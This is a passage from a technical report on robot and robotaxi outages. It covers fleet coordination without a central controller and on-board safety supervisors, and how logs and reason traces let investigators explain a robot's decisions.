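The police attributed the outage to a suspected "system failure", which could mean a crashed server, a broken network, a faulty update or an error in the driving software. The reports of network trouble come from passengers. One told Wang's news outlet that an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause after about 30 minutes. FintecDaily's Chinese-language article *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger, whose car's screen showed a driving-system fault before a customer-service agent blamed the network. Both network explanations may only have repeated an early guess.

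Wang quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a breakdown in communication with the backend was more likely than a driving software failure because so many cars had stopped together. The timing suggests a shared cause, but that could also have been an update or an expired security certificate. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents the lost cloud connection as fact without giving a source.

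The cars' own logs could narrow down the cause. If all the cars received their last valid messages in the same second and every watchdog expired shortly afterwards, the likely cause is a lost connection. If messages kept arriving while the cars stopped, investigators should look at the software or the messages' contents.

No such data has become public. A city transport official promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings, according to FintecDaily. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* reports that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by July. Baidu still had not disclosed it by 5 September.

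The outage also delayed Baidu's competitors. In April, China suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles, which kept companies from enlarging their fleets, starting pilot projects or entering more cities. Reuters relayed this news in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) but could not verify it. The Star's article, which also relies on unnamed sources, adds that regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June and then gradually began issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

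*趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reports that Apollo Go had already resumed normal service in Shenzhen, Chengdu and some other cities by late June. In Wuhan, residents saw its cars on the road again from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, passengers could order rides in three districts (凤凰网科技, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). Apollo Go's risk notice, updated on 18 August, lists network failures and interrupted communication among the risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. FintecDaily notes that the company has not published details of what it fixed.

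### Was stopping the safe choice?

Cruise told WIRED that its cars pulled over and turned on their hazard lights when they had a technical problem or met conditions they could not handle, and that this would remain part of its safety operations. Waymo attributed its confirmation requests to caution. An unnamed industry insider quoted by FintecDaily similarly said the safety system had probably stopped the Wuhan cars by design.

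This reasoning is strongest for a single car. Software that has lost contact often cannot distinguish a crashed server from an attack, and it can no longer call for help if the next junction is too difficult. If the car keeps driving, it may only end up stopping later in a worse place.

The critics object mainly to where the cars stopped and how many stopped together. Zhu argued that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over, and one passenger's account supports this. The passenger's taxi stopped on an elevated ring road and left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. The passenger could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car could evidently still drive, so worn-out hardware or a dead motor does not explain why it had stayed in the lane. The emergency channel was also unreliable. According to 凤凰网科技, the system repeatedly cut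 off one passenger's SOS calls, and the passenger rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected that the "safe stop" function did not adequately allow for how a mass failure would affect traffic. Drivers can usually get round one stationary car, but not several in neighbouring lanes. During the Cruise outage, one driver pulled up behind two stationary cars with a third beside them, and then more cars stopped in the lanes behind him. He escaped by driving over the kerb of the central reservation. A paratransit bus, which carries disabled passengers, was stuck in the same jam.

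Stopped robotaxis can also block one another, as some did during the San Francisco blackout. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff might therefore have had to free particular cars first, which is hard to organise if the remote-assistance system treats each car separately. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by LexisNexis, argued that regulators should respond to a mishandled blackout by demanding proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, damage the network and cause a surge of requests at the same time, while ambulances and fire engines need the streets.

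The critics have the better argument about fleets. Stopping may well be the right choice for one car but a poor rule for 100 cars in the same streets. It is harder to judge whether these cars could have done anything better. An investigator would need to know where each car stopped, which safer places it could have reached and why the software did not choose one of them. The companies' public statements include none of this information. China has since drafted a standard that would require cars to use their on-board systems to handle a lost link.

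### Releasing routes in advance

A warehouse fleet manager can plan for an outage more easily than a taxi company because it controls most of the traffic. Under VDA 5050, a disconnected robot drives on to its last released node. If the fleet manager never releases the same stretch to two robots at once, a whole fleet can do this without the robots getting in each other's way, even if every link fails at the same moment. However, the specification does not cover traffic management logic, so this protection depends on the software the site has bought.

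Floor space limits how far ahead the fleet manager can release routes. Suppose 20 robots share 1,000 m of aisle. If no two robots can hold the same stretch at once, each can have 50 m on average, which lasts 25 seconds at 2 m/s. Each robot would need 600 m to keep driving through a five-minute outage. Even 50 m each would use up all the aisle and leave nowhere to send a robot next. Releasing routes in advance can therefore keep the fleet moving through a short outage, but in a longer one it only lets the robots stop in an orderly way.

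The position of the last released node matters too, because a robot that stops in a junction or in front of a fire door blocks it until someone moves the robot or the link returns. The fleet manager can prevent this by releasing a junction only together with a stopping place beyond it. This works only if the site's watchdog lets the robot reach that place. The 0.5-second watchdog in the earlier example would stop it too early.

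The current version of VDA 5050, 3.0, adds rules for robots that plan their own routes. The fleet manager can define zones such as one-way routes, restricted areas and areas that a robot may enter only with explicit authorisation (VDA, 2026). Robots can also share their planned paths with the fleet manager. A robot that has stored the zones can still obey a one-way rule after it loses its link, but it cannot obtain a new authorisation. Path sharing also stops, because robots send their paths to the fleet manager, not to one another.

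An investigator needs to know which shared part failed. VDA 5050 messages pass through a message server, the *broker*. If the broker crashes, every robot loses its connection, and the broker cannot publish the usual disconnection notices. If only the fleet manager crashes, the robots stay connected to the broker but receive no further route. The specification defines a channel for the robots' connection status but none for the fleet manager's. A robot's log may therefore look the same whether the fleet manager has crashed or has no new orders. To record the difference, the site has to add a heartbeat from the fleet manager.

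### Right of way without a controller

Robots that keep moving past the end of their released routes need another way to share the floor. The simplest is a set of *local right-of-way rules*, which each robot stores and applies using its own map and sensors. One-way aisles and a main aisle with permanent priority require no communication, but they cause some detours.

Other rules need a tie-breaker. If every robot gives way to the one on its right and four robots reach a crossing together, each waits for its neighbour and none moves. The site could let the robot with the lowest serial number go first, if the robots can read one another's numbers, for example from a printed marker. A rule of "first to arrive goes first" is riskier because two robots whose clocks differ by half a second may each calculate that it arrived first.

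Waymo's cars had a local rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. But some of them also asked the operations centre for confirmation, which made them dependent on it again.

Robots can also agree on right of way over a direct radio link. Computer scientists call the underlying problem *mutual exclusion*: only one participant may use a resource at a time. At a warehouse junction, a simple version could work like this:

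1. Robot 17 sends a numbered request to use the junction to every robot that could reach it.
2. Each of the others consents, unless it is already in the junction or has an earlier claim. In that case it holds back its consent until it has left.
3. Robot 17 enters once it has consent from all of them, and announces when it has left.

Robots must never treat a missing reply as consent, because the robot that did not reply may be out of radio range and about to enter. They also need a radio that works without the wireless access points that have just failed. The rule for deciding which robot has the earlier claim should use message numbers and serial numbers, so that it does not depend on synchronised clocks.

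Waiting for every robot becomes impractical in a large fleet, since one flat battery can delay the whole fleet. The robots could instead elect a temporary coordinator, but steel racks may split the fleet into two groups that cannot communicate with each other, and each group might elect its own. The usual safeguard is to require votes from a majority of the whole fleet. In a fleet of 20, a coordinator needs 11 votes, including its own, and two separate groups cannot both have 11 members. A group without a majority has to stop. Robots that are switched off or charging still count towards the 20, because a group that left them out could wrongly treat itself as a majority.

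Reservations also need a time limit, or a robot that breaks down after leaving the junction could keep it closed permanently. A robot may also break down inside the junction, so when a reservation expires, the next robot must check with its own sensors that the junction is empty before it enters. Workers on foot take no part in these agreements, so the robots still need on-board protection against hitting people.

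VDA 5050 covers only communication between robots and the fleet manager, so manufacturers whose robots share a building would have to agree separately on how the robots negotiate with one another.

### Recording a joint decision

Suppose robots 17 and 23 collide at a junction in a robots-only part of the warehouse while the fleet manager is down. Robot 17 had withdrawn request 41 for the junction and sent request 42. It then received robot 23's late consent to request 41, treated it as consent to request 42 and entered. Robot 23's log shows that its consent was to request 41. Without the request numbers, the logs would show only that robot 17 requested the junction, received consent from robot 23 and entered, so the investigator would probably blame robot 23 for entering after agreeing to stay out.

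Each robot therefore has to store its own side of the exchange in enough detail for an investigator to compare the two.

| Each robot records | An investigator can then check |
|---|---|
| Every coordination message it sent or received, with sender, number and local time | Whether both robots had the same information |
| The request that each reply answers, and when the consent expires | Whether a robot acted on old consent |
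| The positions and speeds it used for both robots, and their source | Whether a robot relied on a wrong position |
| The right-of-way rule, its version and any tie-breaker | Whether both robots applied the same rule |
| The order of passage it worked out | Whether the robots reached the same conclusion |
| Replies that never came, and its response | Whether a robot treated silence as consent |
| The members of its group, and the votes for any coordinator | Whether the coordinator had a majority |

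At 200 bytes each and 10 a second, the messages fill only about 7 MB an hour, so a robot can keep complete copies of those it receives as well as those it sends. If the collision destroys robot 23's recorder, robot 17's log will still contain every message it received from robot 23, but not the messages lost in transmission or the reasons that robot 23 never sent.

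## On-board safety supervisors and the reasons they can record

Workers on foot depend on each robot's safety supervisor whether or not the robot is in contact with its central controller. The supervisor's decisions are among the easiest to explain afterwards because it usually applies a few fixed rules to a few measured quantities.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

Many supervisors follow the *Simplex* architecture, which combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw 2008, crediting Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*). A capable controller that is too complex to verify normally drives the robot, but a much simpler, verified safety controller can take over at any time. A decision module chooses between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this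 to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

The decision module reads the robot's position and speed, the positions of nearby obstacles and the command that the capable controller proposes. It must intervene before the robot breaks a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which can no longer stop in time. The module therefore has to keep the robot in what *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls *recoverable* states, from which the safety controller can still prevent harm. The module commonly predicts what would happen if the robot carried out the proposed command for one control cycle and the safety controller then took over. It allows the command if the robot stays safe throughout the prediction.

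Suppose the warehouse robot must stop at least 1.0 m from a person, its safety controller brakes at 1 m/s², and the decision module checks ten times a second. At 2 m/s the robot can travel 0.2 m before the next check, another 0.2 m before the brakes act, and 2 m while braking. The module must switch to the safety controller when a stationary worker is 3.4 m away. At 1.2 m/s the module can wait until the worker is 1.96 m away. The calculation is the same whether the speed request comes from a conventional planner or a neural network, so engineers can update the planner without verifying the supervisor again.

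*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that this protection depends on the decision module and safety controller running in every control cycle. If an operating system crash stops them, nothing checks the next command. A numbered log entry in every cycle would at least let an investigator see when the supervisor stopped running.

### Handing control back

The decision module also needs a rule for ending an override, and Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two designs. An *unlatched* module returns control as soon as the robot is back in a safe state, while a *latched* one leaves the safety controller in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as a set time passing or a person giving approval.

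An unlatched module can make a robot lurch. Once the warehouse robot has stopped 1.3 m from the worker, it is safe again, so the planner regains control. The robot drives forward, and a moment later the module stops it again. Engineers call this rapid switching *chatter*. One remedy is to make the condition for returning control to the planner stricter than the condition for taking it away, for example by requiring the aisle to stay clear for two seconds.

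A latched module avoids chatter but can turn a short override into a long stop. If only staff at the central controller can release the robot, it will stand still until the link returns. An investigator who finds that a robot blocked an aisle for an hour needs to know the reason for the original switch, the release condition, and when the robot met it.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call Simplex and related methods *run-time assurance*. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona and his F-16 fighter went into a dive. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the pilot was the capable but unverified controller, and Auto GCAS was the safety controller, which could perform only one manoeuvre.

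The developers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". One requirement was to record data about every automatic recovery. Pilots could switch the system off or select a mode with smaller safety margins, so an investigator would also need to know those settings.

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), turns this approach into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. An input manager checks the sensor data before a safety monitor uses it. The monitor switches to a recovery function when the aircraft crosses a *trigger threshold*, which engineers set so that the aircraft stays within its *predefined bounds*. For the warehouse robot at 2 m/s, the threshold would be 3.4 m from the worker and the bound would be 1.0 m. If the robot crossed the bound, the whole assurance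 system would have failed.

F3269 also requires that exactly one controller supply the output at any time. This helps an audit, because only one controller can have been in charge at a given moment. However, none of the standard's numbered requirements calls for a record of the switches between controllers, so a manufacturer could satisfy them all and still leave an investigator unable to tell which controller was in charge.

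### Monitors derived from proofs

Verifying a safety controller usually means proving that it keeps a mathematical model of the robot safe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that the proof applies to the real robot only as far as the model matches it. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, addresses this problem by deriving run-time checks from the verified model. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the checks compare the system's state before and after each control cycle and test whether the model allows the change.

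Suppose the proof for the warehouse robot assumes braking of at least 1 m/s². If the robot is moving at 2 m/s when the brakes take effect, it should have slowed to 1.5 m/s or less half a second later. If the floor is wet and the robot is still moving at 1.7 m/s, its motion no longer fits the model, so the proof no longer guarantees safety. A ModelPlex monitor would detect this, but a Simplex monitor that checks only commands would not. The ModelPlex log entry would also help an investigator tell whether the command was bad or was good but relied on a false assumption about the brakes.

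### Deriving a speed limit from the distance

Simplex switches from one controller to another. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler intervention, in which the supervisor changes the requested command only as much as safety requires. The function, h, measures how far the robot is from breaking a limit. For the warehouse robot, with d as the distance to the worker in metres and 1.0 m as the minimum:

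h = d − 1.0

The robot is safe as long as h is not negative. To keep it that way, the supervisor restricts how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The gain γ sets how cautious the robot is. When h is large, it may fall quickly, and when h reaches zero, it may not fall at all. If the worker stands still and the robot drives straight towards them at speed u, the distance shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −u. With a gain of 1 per second, the condition becomes −u ≥ −(d − 1.0), or:

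u ≤ d − 1.0

The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when the worker is 3.0 m away, at up to 0.5 m/s when the worker is 1.5 m away, and not at all at 1.0 m. If it follows the limit exactly from 1.5 m, the spare distance beyond 1.0 m shrinks from 0.5 m to 0.18 m after one second and 0.07 m after two, but never reaches zero.

The supervisor then applies the permitted speed closest to the requested one. For a single speed, this is the smaller of the request and the limit. For an arm with seven joints, the supervisor can find the closest permitted combination of joint speeds by solving a small optimisation problem called a *quadratic program*.

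The formula assumes that the robot can slow down as quickly as the limit falls. To follow the limit exactly, the robot has to decelerate at a rate equal to the gain times its speed. At 2 m/s with a gain of 1 per second, that is 2 m/s², twice what the example robot's brakes can deliver. A gain of 0.5 per second would be within the brakes' capacity, but the robot would have to start slowing 5 m from the worker. Engineers therefore have to take the brakes into account when choosing the gain, and an investigator has to know which gain was in use.

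### The record of an override

Suppose the robot is setting off again with the worker 1.5 m ahead, and the planner requests 1.2 m/s. The limit is 0.5 m/s, so the supervisor cuts the request and writes a short reason trace:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Active limit | Distance to person: minimum 1.0 m, gain 1 per second |
| Measured distance | 1.5 m |
| Requested speed | 1.2 m/s |
| Applied speed | 0.5 m/s |

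Recording the entry takes almost no extra computation, because the supervisor has already calculated every number in it. With a time stamp and a cycle number, the entry fits in about 40 bytes, so 100 entries a second take up about 14 MB an hour.

The entry also records the decision faithfully, because it contains the inputs, rule and output of the calculation that set the speed. An investigator can repeat the subtraction and should get 0.5 m/s. If the result differs, either the record or the software is wrong. The entry is faithful only if the supervisor logs the same values it used. A separate logging program that read the scanner a moment later could record a distance that was not used in the decision.

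The robot should also log its actual speed. If the worker had stepped out 1.5 m ahead of a robot already moving at 1.2 m/s, the applied speed in the entry would still be 0.5 m/s, but the robot would need 0.84 m to stop, including the distance covered while the brakes react, and would stop 0.66 m from the worker.

Entries from cycles without an override are useful too. In the warehouse incident, suppose the watchdog began braking at 14:03:07.80 with the worker standing 3.6 m ahead. The robot would slow early enough to stay within the distance limit and stop 1.6 m from the worker. The supervisor would have nothing to override, so a log of overrides alone would be empty.

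With the distance from every cycle, an investigator could work out what would have happened if the link had held. At a steady 2 m/s, the robot would have come within 3.0 m of the worker 0.3 seconds later. The supervisor would then have ordered it to slow. Allowing for the brakes' reaction time, the robot would have stopped 0.8 m from the worker, avoiding a collision but missing the 1.0 m minimum because the gain is too high for the brakes.

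### Filters on robots with learned policies

Since late 2025, several research groups have tested such supervisors, which they call *safety filters*, on real robot arms. The arms' commands came from learned policies, which are neural networks trained to imitate human demonstrations.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle in the path of an arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer. Their filter modelled the gripper and the obstacle as ellipsoids and used a barrier function to keep them apart. They ran each combination of task and policy 20 times. Every run without the filter ended in a collision. No run with the filter did, but it often stopped the arm from finishing its task.

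| Task and policy | Task completed without filter | With filter | With filter and more varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65–75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75–90% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70–90% |

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the filter pushing the arm into positions missing from the training demonstrations. The last column shows results for policies trained on the same number of demonstrations, but with more varied paths. These policies still needed the filter. Without it, the π0.5 versions avoided a collision in only 65 to 80% of sponge runs, and in 35 to 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

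*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that avoids unfamiliar positions by only slowing or stopping the arm along the path that the policy has planned. The filter can run 1,000 times a second, each time checking whether the arm could still stop before a person reached it. In tasks close to people, such as taking blocks from a moving hand, the paper reports 37% better task success than with filters that change the path. A record of such an override can be very short, since only the speed along a known path has changed. However, braking cannot get an arm around an obstacle that stays put, as in Huang and colleagues' tests.

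A filter must run on board to keep working when the link is lost, and the computing times suggest that this is practical. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, ran both the π0.5 policy and the filter on a laptop processor. The filter guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm of a small arm. It took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cycles, while one call to the policy took about 177 milliseconds. The arm touched a bottle or box that someone moved across its path in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. The difference in collisions is encouraging, but with so few runs, the difference in completed tasks could easily be chance.

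Guarding the whole arm and the object in its grip takes more computing power. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a three-dimensional map of the workspace from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, and updated it 40 times a second. They used the map to calculate a barrier function that is zero at the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. In timing tests on a powerful graphics card, a full update took about 8.5 milliseconds. The filter ran 150 times a second.

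The paper also plots the lowest safety value for each part of the arm, which stayed positive while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. An investigator could use such a record to see which part of the arm came closest to a collision. The paper gives no trial counts for its hardware demonstrations, so they do not provide a failure rate.

### Where the override record falls short

An override record explains why the robot did not carry out a request, but not why the planner commanded it to move at 1.2 m/s towards a person 1.5 m away. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' tests, a record could explain why the arm detoured around the obstacle but not why the policy then failed to finish the task.

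The record can also faithfully describe a decision that was based on a mistake. If the scanner measured 1.5 m when the worker was 1.1 m away, the trace would correctly give the reason for the robot's speed, but that speed would have been too high. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, Agarwal's system misnamed the hazard and guarded a different object. Wilkinson and colleagues' system removes the arm and the objects it has to handle from its map, because otherwise the arm could not pick anything up. A person's hand inside one of the removed areas might be removed too. To find such errors, an investigator needs the raw sensor data and a list of everything the software excluded.

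Limits can also conflict. Suppose the worker 1.5 m ahead walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The distance between them shrinks at the sum of their speeds, so the limit becomes u ≤ 1.5 − 1.0 − 1.6 = −1.1, and the robot would have to reverse at 1.1 m/s or more. If a second worker stands 1.2 m behind it, the robot may reverse at no more than 0.2 m/s, so no speed satisfies both limits.

Designers have to decide in advance what happens when monitors disagree or the supervisor finds no solution. F3269 requires an arbitrator when several monitors may disagree, and some aircraft systems deal with the most critical threat first. When Agarwal's filter finds no solution, it carries out the policy's original command and logs that it did so. The requested and applied commands then match, so without the log entry it would look as if the filter had found the command safe. A useful record therefore shows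 that no solution existed, which limit the supervisor gave up, and by how much the robot broke it.

Filters that are neural networks may have no limit to record. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) deals with hazards that are hard to put into a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag while lifting it. A network learns the safety value, and the filter can test thousands of possible commands against it in 10 milliseconds. The robot can log that value, but an investigator cannot check it by physical measurement.

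In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a barrier function with exact positions from a simulator to train a network for a wheeled robot that drives near a walking person. On the real robot, the network receives three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the requested command, and outputs a safer command directly. The robot needs no distance sensor, but its log would have no measured distance or active limit to show why the command changed.

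## Reason traces from controllers and planners

The reasons missing from a safety supervisor's record are in the software that chose the speed, route and task. That software uses different information at each level of control, so the reasons also take different forms.

| Level | What counts as a reason | What the robot has to log |
|---|---|---|
| Motor loop | The error between target and measurement | Target, measurement, output and any stored values |
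| Optimising controller | The cost terms that favoured the action, and the limits that restricted it | Every cost term for the chosen action and its rivals, and the limits in force |
| Route planner | The cost of each rejected route, or whatever blocked it | The routes compared, their costs and the map version |
| Behaviour tree | The branch taken and the conditions that led to it | The result of each node that ran, and every change in its inputs |
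| Rule-based agent | The beliefs and goals that triggered a plan | Beliefs, goals, the plan and the sensor readings behind them |

### Numbers now, sentences later

If a wheel's target speed is 2.0 m/s and its measured speed is 1.9 m/s, a motor loop with a gain of 20 amperes per m/s responds to the 0.1 m/s error with 2 A of current. Most such loops also keep a running total of past errors, so the same error can produce different currents, and the log has to include that total. The loop has no information about why the target was 2.0 m/s. If each target carries a number identifying the command it came from, an investigator can trace the target to the level that set it.

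A motor loop that runs 1,000 times a second has one millisecond per cycle, which is far too little time to write an explanation. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation system for a home robot that took 1.73 seconds on average to answer a question. The loop would complete about 1,700 cycles in that time. A faster sentence generator would produce too much text, because one ten-word sentence per cycle comes to 36 million words an hour.

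A motor controller needs to log only numbers. The time stamp, target, measurement, running total and output for each cycle fit in 24 bytes, which comes to about 86 MB an hour for one motor at 1,000 cycles a second. Software can later turn any stretch of the log into a sentence. For example, it could summarize 2,000 cycles as "From 14:03:07.80 to 14:03:09.80 the motor slowed the wheel because the target speed fell from 2.0 m/s to zero." An investigator who knows the loop's gains can also recalculate each output and compare it with the log.

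### Cost terms, limits and rejected routes

An optimising controller scores many possible movements and chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses the parts of that total to explain how a ship's automatic system avoids collisions. Every five seconds, the ship's controller adds up seven penalties for each candidate change of speed and course, including penalties for collision risk, breaking navigation rules and leaving the planned course. To explain why the controller chose one manoeuvre over another, the software reports the penalty on which the chosen manoeuvre did better by the largest amount.

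The same method could explain why the warehouse robot slowed down for a worker standing at the edge of the aisle:

| Cost | Hold 2 m/s | Swing wide | Slow to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Delay | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Leaving the planned path | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Total | 9.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 |

The robot slowed instead of holding its speed because slowing reduced the risk of collision. It slowed instead of swinging wide mainly because this kept it on its path. Both reasons are faithful, since they come from the costs that the controller used, but both omit the delay, which counted against slowing down. A ship's officer with little time may prefer a single reason, but an auditor needs the whole table, because a badly chosen weight, such as too low a weight on collisions, may never appear among the reasons that the software selects.

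Jose and colleagues showed their explanations to four experienced marine officers, who each judged four simulated encounters. The officers' responses suggest that the explanations helped them understand the system's objectives and were most valuable when several vessels were involved, but could also add to the workload. Four people are too few to show whether such explanations lead to better decisions.

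The method draws its reasons only from costs, but many controllers also have hard limits that they must obey whatever the cost. A limit is *binding* if the controller would have chosen differently without it. Suppose a controller minimises the cost (u − 1.2)², where u is the speed in m/s, but a limit requires u ≤ 0.5. It chooses 0.5 m/s, although the cost is lowest at 1.2 m/s. The *Lagrange multiplier* measures how fast the cost would fall if engineers loosened the limit, and here it is 2 × (1.2 − 0.5) = 1.4. With a limit of 1.5 m/s, the controller would choose 1.2 m/s and the multiplier would be zero. Many optimisation programs already calculate multipliers, so a robot can log them with little extra computation. Without them, an investigator might attribute a choice to the costs when a limit forced it.

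Investigators can explain a planner's choice of route by looking at the routes it rejected. If the robot took a 60 m route when a 48 m one existed, a log entry such as "aisle 4 blocked since 13:58" explains the detour. But planners rarely work out every route, because common search methods stop once no unfinished route can beat the best one found. The log can therefore give only a minimum length for the unfinished routes. To evaluate one of these, an investigator can rerun the planner with that route forced, using the same map and software version, and should label the result as a later calculation.

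### Counterfactual explanations of a behaviour tree

Many robots choose their tasks with a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of conditions and actions that the software works through from left to right, many times a second. Each pass is a *tick*. A *sequence* node runs its branches in order until one fails. A *fallback* node runs its branches in order until one succeeds. A small tree for the warehouse robot could look like this:

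- Fallback
  - Sequence
    - Condition: is the last valid message less than 0.5 seconds old?
    - Action: follow the order
  - Action: pull into the next bay if it is free, otherwise stop

While the link works, the condition succeeds and the robot follows its order. When the link fails, the condition fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback node moves on to the last action. If the next bay is occupied, the robot stops in the aisle.

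*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a method for answering questions of the form "Why A and not B?" about a behaviour tree's decisions. The software first builds a *causal model*, a graph of which nodes and variables affect which others. It then sets one variable at a time to a different value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and keeps each change that would have turned A into B. Each answer gives a reason and a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened otherwise.

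| Forced change | Would the robot have followed its order? | Would it have pulled into the bay? |
|---|---|---|
| Last message less than 0.5 s old | Yes | No |
| Condition node returns success | Yes | No |
| Next bay free | No | Yes |

To explain why the robot did not follow its order, the software would therefore give the age of the last message and the failed condition. To explain why the robot stopped instead of pulling into the bay, it would report that the bay was occupied. It would not cite the lost link, because with a working link the robot would have neither stopped nor pulled into the bay. If pulling in also required the bay to be wide enough, and the bay was occupied and too narrow, no single change would be enough to make the robot pull in. The software would then try changes in pairs, then in larger groups up to a set maximum.

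The robot has to log every change in the variables, the result of each node that runs, and any action it chose. Starting from the initial values, the software can replay these changes up to the moment in question. It then reruns the nodes with altered inputs, so it needs the original code. The nodes also have to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. A condition that reads the clock could break this rule, because in a rerun a week later the last message would be a week old unless the software used the logged age.

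To test the method, Love and colleagues generated 450 random combinations of trees and surroundings, then flipped one variable at a time and compared the robot's simulated behaviour before and after. The behaviour changed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and the method's answers included the flipped variable in all 687. The answers also included it in all 196 relevant runs with a larger tree of 33 nodes, for a simulated robot that leads memory exercises. The search took at most 1.3 seconds.

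The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because flipping the variable back restores the original behaviour, and the search tries exactly that change on a model that matches the simulation. The larger tree also gave an average of about 10 answers per question, and as many as 37, so an investigator would still have to decide which ones mattered. On a real robot, the main danger is an incomplete model. If engineers have not recorded that a tall load can block the antenna, the search will stop at the age of the last message without identifying the load, and the answer will not show that anything is missing.

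The paper also compares the method with two language models that received the same information. Their answers included the flipped variable in only 6 to 53% of runs, and the smaller model usually cited at least one variable that did not exist. Both models were small and dated from around the start of 2025, so these rates do not show how current models would perform. An investigator would still have to check any model's answer against the tree, which takes about a second with a counterfactual rerun. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether the answers help people.

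### One central module or several explainers

A rule-based agent can produce explanations closer to those that people give. The design by Luckcuck and colleagues for a rover in a nuclear waste store uses a *belief-desire-intention* agent. This program holds logical statements about its surroundings (beliefs), long-term goals (desires) and the goals it is currently pursuing (intentions), and selects a plan to match them. The design limits neural networks to narrower jobs such as recognising objects, so the choice of plan remains readable.

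The agent could also explain actions the rover has not taken. If an inspector asked why the rover cannot go to waypoint X, the agent would evaluate the instruction without carrying it out and might find that X is too close to a storage drum. Inspectors could test safety rules this way before anyone connects the software to a rover. The agent would have to be modified for such dry runs, and Luckcuck and colleagues have not built the system.

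The central module that receives all the rover's information can become a bottleneck. If it took two milliseconds to handle a message, it could process 500 a second, but a single motor loop produces 1,000. An uncompressed high-definition camera adds about 190 MB a second. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore let components communicate directly, provided that the central module receives the same information at the same time. This removes the delay but makes the central record weaker evidence, because a copy can arrive late or go missing, and the record may then differ from what the brakes or the planner received. A crash of the central module would also stop the robot from both making decisions and explaining them.

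HEXAR leaves the robot's existing software unchanged and adds an explainer for each part of it. On the home robot, the explainer for speech fills in a fixed template, a language model interprets the navigation logs, and a counterfactual search like the one for behaviour trees explains requests for human help. If a task has failed, a selector picks the explainer for the part that failed. Otherwise, the selector uses a language model to choose an explainer based on the wording of the question. Everything can run on a consumer graphics card, without a communications link.

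Love and colleagues staged 20 situations on the real robot, such as an obstacle in its way or a person who refused to help. They recorded three versions of each and asked three questions about every recording, which made 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version of HEXAR that ran every explainer and merged the answers.

| | HEXAR | One language model | All explainers merged |
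|---|---|---|---|
| Found the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Correct cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

Extra information can spoil a correct answer. When the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger, the merged version gave the right reason but falsely added that the plan had also been wrong. The selector made only one mistake in 180 cases.

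The results are encouraging because the explanations came from recordings of a real robot, as they would in an investigation. The scores may still be too high. Three of the authors judged the answers, though without knowing which system had produced each one, and the team had built the explainers for the same kinds of failure that it staged. Each situation also had one main cause in one part of the software. In the warehouse incident, the watchdog and the scanner may have acted at almost the same time. A selector that picks one explainer would explain one of them clearly and omit the other. The HEXAR design allows several explainers to answer, but the tested version always chose one.

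### Explaining marine vehicles from a distance

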